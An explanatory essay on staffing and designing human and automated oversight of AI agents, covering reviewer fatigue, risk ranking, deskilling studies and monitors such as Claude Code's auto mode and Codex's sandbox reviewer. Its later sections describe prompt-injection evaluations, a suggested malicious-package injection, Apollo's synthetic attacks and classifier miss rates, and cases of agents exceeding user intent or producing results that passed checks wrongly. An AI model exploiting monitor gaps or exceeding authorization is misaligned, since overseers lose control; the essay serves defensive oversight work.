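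The public and AI experts disagree about some AI harms more than others. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. But the two groups were about equally concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (66% of the public and 70% of the experts) and about biased decisions (55% of each). Neither group's ranking measures actual harm. The experts know more about how the systems work, but not necessarily more about what happens to a customer whose complaint disappears.

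Dread alone doesn't determine what people worry about either. Few outcomes are more dreadful than human extinction, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of it have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more readily over nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They come from organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they tested what persuades people rather than which harms are greatest.

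### Does one worry drive out another?

If people had a limited amount of concern, each warning about one failure would reduce their concern about the others. The psychologist Elke Weber applied this idea of a "finite pool of worry" to climate change in 2006. Some critics make a similar argument about warnings that AI could cause human extinction, saying these warnings distract from harms AI is already causing, such as bias.

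Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the result as support for a general presumption that concern about one AI risk doesn't displace concern about others.

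The experiments are good evidence against a strict version of the finite pool, at least for AI. But they measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, and people can call two risks serious while acting on only one. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

An hour reviewers spend looking for rogue agents is an hour they can't spend on refunds, however worried they are about both. The invented company could test whether a warning also diverts attention within each review by warning half the team about leaked addresses, then comparing how many seeded duplicate refunds each half caught. If the warned half caught fewer, their attention had shifted, even if they said they were as concerned about refunds as before.

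### When a worry is not an error

Slovic did not think the public was simply wrong. In the ranking study, lay participants estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than any other hazard on the list, but still ranked it the riskiest. They were worried about what could happen in a disastrous year. A figure for average deaths leaves that out, along with whether people agreed to run the risk and whether those who bear it receive any of the benefit.

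These considerations apply to AI agents too. A customer whose address an agent sends to a stranger never agreed to let the agent handle it, while the company chose to use the agent and keeps the savings. Many people would regard $5,000 of harm to that customer as worse than a $5,000 loss to the company, and no measurement can prove them wrong. Public alarm can also cost the company money if customers leave because of a minor but shocking failure, as the social amplification framework would predict.

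But this defence doesn't cover every worry. Someone who believes that homicide kills as many people as stroke is wrong about the numbers, whatever they value. The company can often distinguish factual errors from differences in values by asking reviewers how frequent a failure is and, separately, how bad one instance would be. If reviewers think leaks are ten times as common as they are, the company should show them the figures. If reviewers know the frequency and still consider leaks especially serious, the company should consider their view when deciding how much weight to give leaks.

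### Listing what could go wrong

Engineers have methods for finding failures that nobody is worrying about. One of the oldest is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military began using in the late 1940s. A team divides a process into steps. For each step, they ask how it could fail, what might cause the failure, what would happen as a result and how someone would notice.

An agent that handles complaints might read a message, sort it, reply or pass it to a colleague, and close the case. At the sorting step, the team can ask what happens if the agent mistakes a complaint for spam and deletes it, even if no one is afraid of that failure. The customer gets no answer, and a product fault may go unreported. A link in the message could be enough to cause the mistake. Almost nothing would reveal it, because the deleted complaint leaves no open case and a customer who gives up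 won't write again.

FMEA examines one step at a time, so it can miss harm that arises when every part does its job correctly. For example, one agent may approve a refund by chat while another approves the same refund by email. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is better suited to such cases. Analysts start with the losses a company wants to avoid, then work out how each instruction in the system could contribute to them by being absent, wrong, badly timed or applied for too long.

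In traditional FMEA, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. This can be misleading because the scores are ranks rather than amounts. A catastrophic failure that almost never happens (10 × 1 × 5) gets the same total as a trivial one that happens fairly often (2 × 5 × 5). Where a company can estimate actual rates and losses, it should use those:

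Loss remaining per day = failures per day × loss from each × share that existing checks don't stop

Suppose the invented company's reviewers vote on which of four failure modes worries them most, and an analyst then estimates each part of the formula. These estimates replace the earlier single figure of $5,000 per harmful action.

| Failure mode | Rank by worry | Failures per day | Loss from each | Stopped by existing checks | Loss remaining per day | Rank by expected harm |
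|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent erases a business client's records | 1 | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | 50% | $5,000 | 3 |
| Agent sends an address to a stranger | 2 | 10 | $5,000 | 10% | $45,000 | 2 |
| Agent pays a refund twice | 3 | 60 | $1,500 | 95% | $4,500 | 4 |
| Agent deletes a genuine complaint | 4 | 30 | $2,000 | 5% | $57,000 | 1 |

The failure that worries reviewers least does the most harm. Duplicate refunds would have ranked first by frequency and severity alone, at $90,000 a day, but the accounts department recovers nearly all of the money. The three estimates need to be separate because the analyst would have missed this by asking only how "risky" each failure was.

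The ranking also depends on a value judgement. If the company weights harm to customers who never accepted the risk at one and a half times the loss alone, the figure for leaks rises to $67,500. Lost complaints harm customers too, and they stay in first place if the company applies the same weight to them. Colleagues can challenge the weight more easily when it is written down than when it is an unstated part of how alarmed someone feels.

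### Recording what nobody knows

The figures for erased records are much less certain than those for refunds. Suppose no agent has erased a client's records in 300 days of operation; the rate could still be above zero. When something has not happened in n independent trials, the highest rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. Here that is 3 in 300, or once every 100 days, and the analyst has used this upper limit. The $1 million loss is also a guess. If it were $10 million, the remaining loss would be $50,000 a day and erased records would move up to second place. The company should therefore record a range for each estimate and find out more about those that could change the ranking.

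A clean test record calls for the same caution. Willison relays Anthropic's report that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, in an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from a firm called Trajectory Labs. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as 0.4%. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and if repeated attempts at one scenario usually end the same way, the rate could be as high as about 4%. Neither figure covers new kinds of attack, such as one Willison suggests, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the code.

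The company also needs to keep its classifications from drifting as NASA's did. It can require anyone who lowers a failure's priority to explain why the failure happens and what prevents harm, and not accept the absence of harm so far as an explanation. The Columbia investigators found that engineers knew what was happening to the foam and the seals but never understood why. Reviewers should also see the running total for each type of failure, because someone who reviews a single unnecessary record search and finds it harmless may not realize that there are 200 a day.

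### Turning the ranking into hours

Review time is best spent where a reviewer can prevent the most harm per hour, which isn't always on the failure with the highest expected loss. Some failures need no review because the company can prevent them directly. For example, if agents have no good reason to delete complaints, the company can remove their permission to do so.

If they do need that permission, reviewers can use the ranking to decide where to look. Suppose agents delete 3,000 messages a day from the complaints inbox, including 30 genuine complaints. Reading all 3,000 at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours and costs $2,250. Reviewers who catch half of the mistaken deletions would prevent about $28,500 in losses. Spending the same 25 hours on actions chosen at random from everything the agents do would prevent about $170.

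Despite that large advantage, spending all 120 of the team's daily hours on the list would leave no time for failures that nobody thought of. Reviewers with a checklist may also overlook what isn't on it, like the radiologists who missed the gorilla while looking for nodules. The company might therefore reserve a tenth of its reviewing time, 12 hours a day, for unexpected failures. The right share can't be calculated because it depends on how much the analysis missed.

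Reading random actions is a slow way to find rare failures. Twelve hours a day is enough for 1,440 reviews, so a reviewer would see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 actions about once every 69 days, and might not recognise it. Some of the time is probably better spent on things that already look odd, such as an unexplained near miss or a customer's message that fits no category. People who didn't draw up the list should do some of this reading, because they are less likely to overlook the same failures.

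## Designing the reviewer's job

Reviewers who know which failures to look for can still get tired, defer to the agent or approve actions without reading them. A company can redesign the job to make this less likely, but most changes take time away from reviewing. If the team stays the same size, a change that doubles the length of each review prevents more harm only if it more than doubles the catch rate.

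Suppose the invented company's 20 reviewers look at 14,400 randomly chosen actions a day and catch half of the harmful ones they see. After each of these changes, they would need a higher catch rate to stop the same number:

| Change | Actions reviewed per day | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,400 | 50% |
| An hour of practice a week | 13,920 | 52% |
| A five-minute break after every 25 minutes | 12,000 | 60% |
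| A second reader for every action | 7,200 | 100% |
| Two-minute reviews instead of 30 seconds | 3,600 | 200%, which is impossible |

Breaks and practice could plausibly make up for the reviewing time they use. Second readers and much slower reviews can't do so while the team is reading a random sample, so the company should save them for a short list of risky actions that its reviewers have time to finish.

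### Fewer and larger decisions

People can approve a plan or check a finished piece of work instead of approving every command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend setting limits within which an agent needs no approval, and having it present completed work in batches so that people can judge related actions together. Many users of coding agents already work in large steps. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction set off around 10 actions on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

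If the invented company's reviewers approved actions in batches of ten, they would face 100,000 decisions a day instead of 1,000,000. Reviewing every batch would take 139 people at 30 seconds a batch and 556 at two minutes. At five minutes, batching would not reduce the number of reviewers needed. About 1 batch in 1,000 would contain a harmful action, which might help a little because people miss fewer failures when failures are more common. But reviewers would have to find the harmful action among nine harmless ones.

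Checking every item can also be demoralising. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's weaknesses. But some concentrated on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a reason not to leave the choice entirely to reviewers. The workshops were about how people experienced the job, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors.

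An agent's actions may also differ from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to its actions. Someone who approves only the plan still needs to watch the work or check it afterwards.

### Do experienced users supervise differently, or just less?

Many users move from approving individual actions to watching the agent work as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

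Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That is a reasonable account of how supervision changes, but the figures don't show that people supervise as well as before. Some of the rise in interruptions probably comes from turning off approvals, since a user who no longer sees permission requests can object only by interrupting. Anthropic would have to count refusals and interruptions together to tell whether people object more or less overall.

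Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves in another 14%.

Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs. In the study of expertise, an instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions and one from an expert to about 12. If new and experienced users differed by the same amount, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though they rose per turn. Expertise at a task is different from experience with Claude Code, so this only illustrates how much the result can depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action.

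Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. Users who reached 750 sessions did so within five months of signing up, so they were unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

But the biggest gap is that nobody counted the failures users missed. In 1,000 turns, 100 of which go wrong, a new user might interrupt 50, including 30 that are going wrong, while an experienced user might interrupt 90, including 20 that are going wrong. The experienced user would interrupt more but catch 20% of the failures instead of 30%. Real experienced users might instead catch more failures than new users, and the published interruption rates would look the same.

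Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company interprets this fall as a sign that the agent can handle more autonomy, and the rise in interruptions among other users as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations could be right, but if good supervision can either raise or lower the number of interruptions, that number is a poor measure of supervision. Seeding failures in the sessions of new and experienced users and checking whether they catch them would be a more direct test.

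### What auditing, watching and steering involve

Users who stop approving each action have to supervise in other ways, and *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) shows how demanding these can be. Passi and Singh, working for the research institute Data & Society, did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks properly.

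In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the numbers passed the team's automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they audited how the agent had reached its answer.

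Auditing of this kind can take much longer than reading the result. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A reviewer who read them all might still not know why an agent chose one tool over another.

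A reviewer who watches an agent as it works has less time to interpret the same information. A researcher at the laboratory relied on a few telling signs rather than trying to follow everything. When an agent analysed a walking fly, he checked whether the plotted movements of its left and right legs alternated, because if they didn't, an earlier step had gone wrong. The same approach could work for supervising a live agent, though he was only inspecting plots. The leg check misses some errors. For example, one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame while the legs in the plot still alternate.

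Steering means giving the agent instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory team debated how much of the method to put into a prompt. An agent can misunderstand the task if it gets little guidance, but a scientist who writes detailed guidance has already done much of the thinking. In one small experiment, the detailed prompt also cost more to run. At the invented company, someone could tell the refund agent to look for earlier refunds on the same order, but only if they had foreseen that it might pay twice.

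Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on part of an answer to see the steps behind it. They also want employers to give reviewers time, training and clear authority to stop an agent or revoke its access. The cases give good reason to follow this advice, but they come from a team whose job was to scrutinise agents. They also don't show how common such errors are or how much the recommendations would help.

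### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

Radiologists did much worse when they saw a wrong AI suggestion, so it makes sense to have reviewers reach their own judgement before seeing the AI's. At the invented company, the screen could show the order and the customer's messages but hide the proposed refund. The reviewer would enter the amount owed, and software would compare it with the proposed refund.

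Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording the reviewer's view first because it guards against anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an answer one has already seen. It also leaves a record the company can audit. They didn't test this practice on people overseeing agents, and they note early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

The design can fail if reviewers enter a quick guess, knowing they will see the agent's answer a moment later, and then change theirs to match. The company should therefore keep both answers and check how often reviewers abandon a correct one.

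The other problem is time, since working out a refund from scratch may take two minutes. With code, the reviewer would have to write the program, which defeats the purpose of using an agent. A quicker method is to ask the reviewer what the task should require before showing what the agent did. A reviewer who has written down that a change should affect only the payment page is more likely to question why it also affects customer records.

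### Shorter shifts and rotation

Breaks have better support, because an interruption can reverse the vigilance decrement. At the invented company, a five-minute break in every half hour would make up for the lost reviewing time if it raised the average catch rate from 50% to 60%.

They can't do much about misses that fatigue doesn't explain, which included most of those in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands.

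Rotating people between tasks may also restore attention, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest sharing long or high-stakes agent tasks among several people. But each handover takes time, because someone who takes over partway through a task has to learn what the agent has done so far. If that means reading a log like the one about presidents' birthplaces, they can't supervise anything for the first half hour. It is usually better to rotate people when a task ends. For agents that run for many hours, the company should allow time for the two reviewers to talk during the handover.

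### Friction before consequential actions

A deliberate pause can be useful before an action that nobody can undo, even though agent developers usually try to remove delays. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the invented company, 8,000 actions a day would need this extra check, and 20 reviewers could spend 54 seconds on each. The company's share is probably higher, however, because its agents write to customers all day. At 3%, reviewers would have about 14 seconds per action and would be overloaded again.

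The question reviewers have to answer during a pause also matters. Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. Such a question might prompt real thought once or twice a day, but a reviewer who has to justify 400 approvals a day will probably start pasting in "matches order". A stock answer is harder to give when the question asks for a fact that reviewers can find only by opening the order, such as the date of the last refund. Software can also check that answer. A correct date shows that the reviewer looked at the order, but they may still not have thought about it.

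Friction can also weaken review. *Bias in the Loop* found that people accepted more wrong suggestions when flagging them meant extra work. Stopping an agent should therefore be at least as easy as approving its action, and the reviewer can fill in the details later.

An agent can pause its own work to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, and an agent won't ask about a problem it hasn't detected.

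### When a second reader helps

If two reviewers each catch half of the harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%, because only a quarter (0.5 × 0.5) get past both. In practice their misses are often related, since some harmful actions are hard for anyone to spot.

Suppose the agent attaches an explanation to each action, and for half of the harmful actions the explanation is persuasive. Each reader catches 20% of those and 80% of the rest, which is still 50% overall. The two readers together now catch only 66%:

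| Harmful actions | One reader catches | Two readers catch |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive explanation | 20% | 36% |
| Unpersuasive explanation | 80% | 96% |
| Average | 50% | 66% |

A second reviewer adds nothing if both reviewers always make the same mistakes. Two people who read the same AI summary are not independent reviewers, even if they work separately, because neither can notice what the summary omits, such as a stranger's email address.

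Even without shared advice, people and software make some of the same mistakes. In Anthropic's test, people blocked only 5% of the commands that the automated classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

The company can get more from a second reader by hiding the first reader's verdict and the agent's explanation, and showing the underlying records instead. Mitchell and colleagues add that a person who benefits from an approval should not oversee it. Each reader may still relax because someone else is checking, so the company needs to plant failures to see what the pair catches.

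### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they think the damage can last. Building on Bainbridge's argument about automation, they reason that people who delegate work to agents get less practice in finding evidence, questioning it and doing the task themselves, and so become worse at spotting the agent's mistakes.

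They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired person approves an AI's fluent plan without much thought. If the developer trains on that approval as a sign of success, the next version may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. People would then scrutinise its work even less.

To prevent this, they propose steps for both developers and employers. Besides friction, better-chosen decisions, breaks and rotation, they recommend regular practice, training in how to evaluate AI outputs, and rewards for careful work instead of volume. They also suggest tracking signs that attention is weakening, such as reviews getting shorter while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that a metric can lose its value once people are judged by it.

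Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. That research is good evidence that people often over-rely on AI and lose attention. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker, and includes developers' own accounts and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Writing an essay with AI differs from overseeing an agent, so the study can't establish that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it only as a potential one. *The Oversight Fallacy* isn't independent support, since Passi is an author of both papers.

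Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| The effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines | Search engines return results to evaluate, while agents take actions that people must authorise, and agents are changing too fast for people to adapt |
| Better explanations and logs will solve the problem | These help, but explanations can mislead, and no interface can fix fatigue or a badly organised job |
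| Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary | This depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and training on poor human approvals could make matters worse |

The reply about tools is the most convincing, because a clearer screen can't give a reviewer more time or the authority to stop an agent. The reply about adaptation explains why learning to oversee agents is hard, but not why people would fail to learn. Experienced Claude Code users have at least changed their habits, though nobody knows whether they catch more problems.

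### Evidence on loss of skill

More direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance.

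They compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

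The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it didn't randomly assign doctors to start using AI or continue without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, differences between patients and the season as other possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so any loss in detection may have mainly affected less dangerous growths.

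A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
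| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found no significant difference in either group's results between the first and last periods. A modest loss is still possible, because the less experienced group's patients were older in the last period, and older patients tend to have more polyps, which could have hidden a decline. A drop in detection of smaller growths would not have shown up either.

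The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have developed a habit of relying on the software without losing their underlying skill. The invented company could still have a problem if its automated help failed for a day, because its reviewers, like the Polish doctors, would normally work with it.

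### Regular practice without AI

The Polish doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations after it arrived (648 of 1,382). If AI caused the fall, this ordinary unaided work was not enough to prevent it, even though the usual remedy for fading skill is to have people do the task themselves from time to time.

Practice may work better if people learn how they did. The invented company could give reviewers an hour a week to settle old refund cases without seeing the agent's answer, then show them the correct results. The team would complete 480 fewer reviews a day, but a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 52% would make up for the loss.

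New staff may need more than an hour. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but the researchers couldn't detect a lasting improvement after it was gone. Someone hired only to check a refund agent may likewise never learn to handle refunds by working alongside it, so the company should have them process some refunds themselves first.

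## Using automated monitors to choose what people see

Even rested and practised reviewers can only catch harmful actions they are shown. When the invented company picks actions at random, its 20 reviewers see one or two of the day's 100 harmful ones. An automated monitor is software that examines an agent's actions and blocks some or flags others for people to review. With a monitor, reviewers can spend the same hours on actions that are much more likely to be harmful. How much harm they then stop depends largely on how many false alarms they have to read.

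### From an action to a decision

A monitor can let an action through, block it or escalate it to a person. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, does all three. Anthropic illustrates this mode with a case adapted from its incident log, in which a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of a program's code).

The agent starts by listing the branches. Auto mode allows this without a check, because reading and searching can't change anything. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. Other commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier.

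The agent then tries to delete branches from the server. The classifier's fast first stage, which is instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no verdict. If the verdict is to block, a second stage reasons through the action and makes the final decision. This stage applies more than 20 default rules, on matters such as destroying data or weakening security, and checks whether the user authorised this action. It blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion can't be undone, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

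After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If no user is present, the session ends instead.

On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If its errors were independent, the chance of it blocking three harmless actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. Three consecutive blocks therefore suggest that the agent is still trying to do something forbidden, or that the classifier is repeating the same mistake. Twenty blocks spread across a session are weaker evidence, because a session with 5,000 checked actions would average 20 false alarms.

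In both cases, a person takes over when something seems wrong, after watching little of what came before. Bainbridge thought this was the hardest position for an operator. Users may do better than the testers who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, because users know the classifier has flagged a problem, but Anthropic doesn't report how well users do.

Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built a simpler monitor. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how it sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. That suited a team of engineers checking their own agents, but at the invented company the remaining 10% would be 100,000 actions a day, enough to occupy 139 reviewers at 30 seconds per action.

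Zhou dropped the prototype when auto mode arrived, but he still manually checks the code reviews that Claude writes for colleagues. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Rules like these select actions for human review by their consequences, so they work even when the classifier flags nothing. But they are practical only where such actions are uncommon, so they would not suit the invented company, whose agents write to customers all day.

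OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, where it can edit certain files but not reach the internet. This reduces what has to be judged, because a second agent, the monitor, reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the monitor, which denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

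At the same rates, the hypothetical company's staff would get 300 requests a day and could spend 24 minutes on each. But its agents act outside any sandbox, issuing refunds and sending emails, so a much larger share of their actions would need checking.

### How many alerts are real

The number of alerts depends mostly on harmless actions, because there are so many of them. The share of alerts that are real is

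(prevalence × catch rate) ÷ (prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate)

Suppose the invented company's monitor catches 89% of harmful actions, the rate auto mode's classifier achieved on dangerous commands, and flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 89 of the day's 100 harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers get 10,088 alerts, of which 0.9% are for harmful actions.

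That is still about 90 times the prevalence in a random sample. If reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they see, they stop 44 or 45 a day, compared with fewer than one when they review a random sample. If they catch only 13.6%, they stop about 12 a day.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% while keeping the catch rate at 89% reduces the alerts to 1,089, of which 8.2% are real. The company would need a better monitor to do this, because making the current monitor's threshold stricter also lowers its catch rate. In signal detection theory, a monitor that catches 89% with 1% false alarms has a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.55. At a threshold strict enough for 0.1% false alarms, the same monitor catches about 68%. Keeping the catch rate at 89% would require a sensitivity of about 4.3.

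| Monitor | Alerts per day | Real alerts | Stopped if reviewers catch 50% | Stopped if reviewers catch 13.6% | Stopped if the monitor blocks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% catch rate, 1% false alarms | 10,088 | 0.9% | 44 or 45 | 12 | 89 |
| Same monitor, stricter threshold | 1,068 | 6.4% | 34 | 9 | 68 |
| Better monitor, 0.1% false alarms | 1,089 | 8.2% | 44 or 45 | 12 | 89 |

The table holds the reviewers' catch rate fixed, which probably understates the benefit of fewer alerts. The 20 reviewers have about 43 seconds per alert when there are 10,088 alerts, and more than six and a half minutes when there are around 1,100. The stricter threshold would be the better choice if the extra time raised their catch rate from 50% to at least 66%.

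It would also reduce each reviewer's load to about nine alerts an hour, within the manageable range of 6 to 12 in control-room standards. With a 1% false alarm rate, each reviewer would face 84 alerts an hour.

A very low alert rate can also be a sign that a monitor is missing harmful actions. The monitor on Anthropic's research agents blocked about 1 decision in 47,000 in August 2026. At that rate, the invented company's monitor would block 21 actions a day, so it could stop at most 21 of the 100 harmful ones.

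### Should a person decide after the monitor has?

The last column of the table shows more harm stopped without people than with them. If the monitor holds every flagged action until a reviewer decides, the reviewer can mistakenly release a harmful action but can't stop anything the monitor let through. Adding reviewers therefore can't increase the number of harmful actions stopped at this stage, but it allows harmless actions to be released.

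How much that matters depends on the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action. At the earlier assumed loss of $5,000 per harmful action, automatic blocking with a 1% false alarm rate prevents $445,000 in losses a day. If reviewers release half of the blocked harmful actions, prevented losses fall to $222,500 a day, and the reviewers' time costs $10,800. Even if they also release every harmless action, review is worthwhile only when a wrong block costs more than about $23 on average.

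A wrong block probably matters much less when a coding agent can try another route than when a customer needs a refund to pay the rent. The company could let blocks of the first kind stand and have people review only the second kind. It could also have reviewers lift a block only if they find positive evidence that the action is harmless. A hurried reviewer who is unsure would then leave the block in place.

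Some actions are dangerous enough to rule out without asking anyone. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Why people stop responding to alarms

When most alarms are false or unimportant, people respond to them less, a decline known as alert fatigue. This could happen to the company's reviewers at a 1% false alarm rate. Each would get about 504 alerts a day, of which four or five would be real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.1% of the time.

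Security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks for intruders, have worked under similar conditions for years. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They also report that 71% of staff in these centres experience burnout. That figure does not measure how many intrusions analysts miss because of false alarms, and night shifts and short staffing could also cause burnout.

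The picture-search experiments provide better evidence about missed alerts. People missed far more of the tools when only 1 picture in 100 contained one, and real alerts are about as rare in a queue where they make up 0.9% of the total. Reviewers may be warier of an item that software has flagged than of an ordinary picture, but that wariness is likely to fade after a few hundred false alarms.

The invented company could measure how false alarms affect its own reviewers. It could give half of them the queue from the strict threshold and half the queue from the lax one, which would contain more false alarms. Both groups would get the same time for each alert and the same seeded failures. If the second group caught fewer of those failures, the false alarms themselves would be the cause. Without equal time per alert, haste could just as well explain the difference.

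### What else is known about auto mode's accuracy

Anthropic measured the 89% catch rate on commands it chose for an experiment. Its other tests suggest that the rate varies with the kind of failure.

The most realistic test used 52 actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions and that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because there were so few cases. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. It therefore leaves out failures that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for software to detect too.

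Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode on synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

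This is good evidence of a real improvement because the attacks were unseen. As Anthropic points out, it doesn't give a miss rate for ordinary work, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

The evaluation in which all 720 prompt injection attempts failed is limited evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. When the same newest Claude models ran without auto mode or other added safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded (about 1 in 1,100), so there was little left for the monitor to block.

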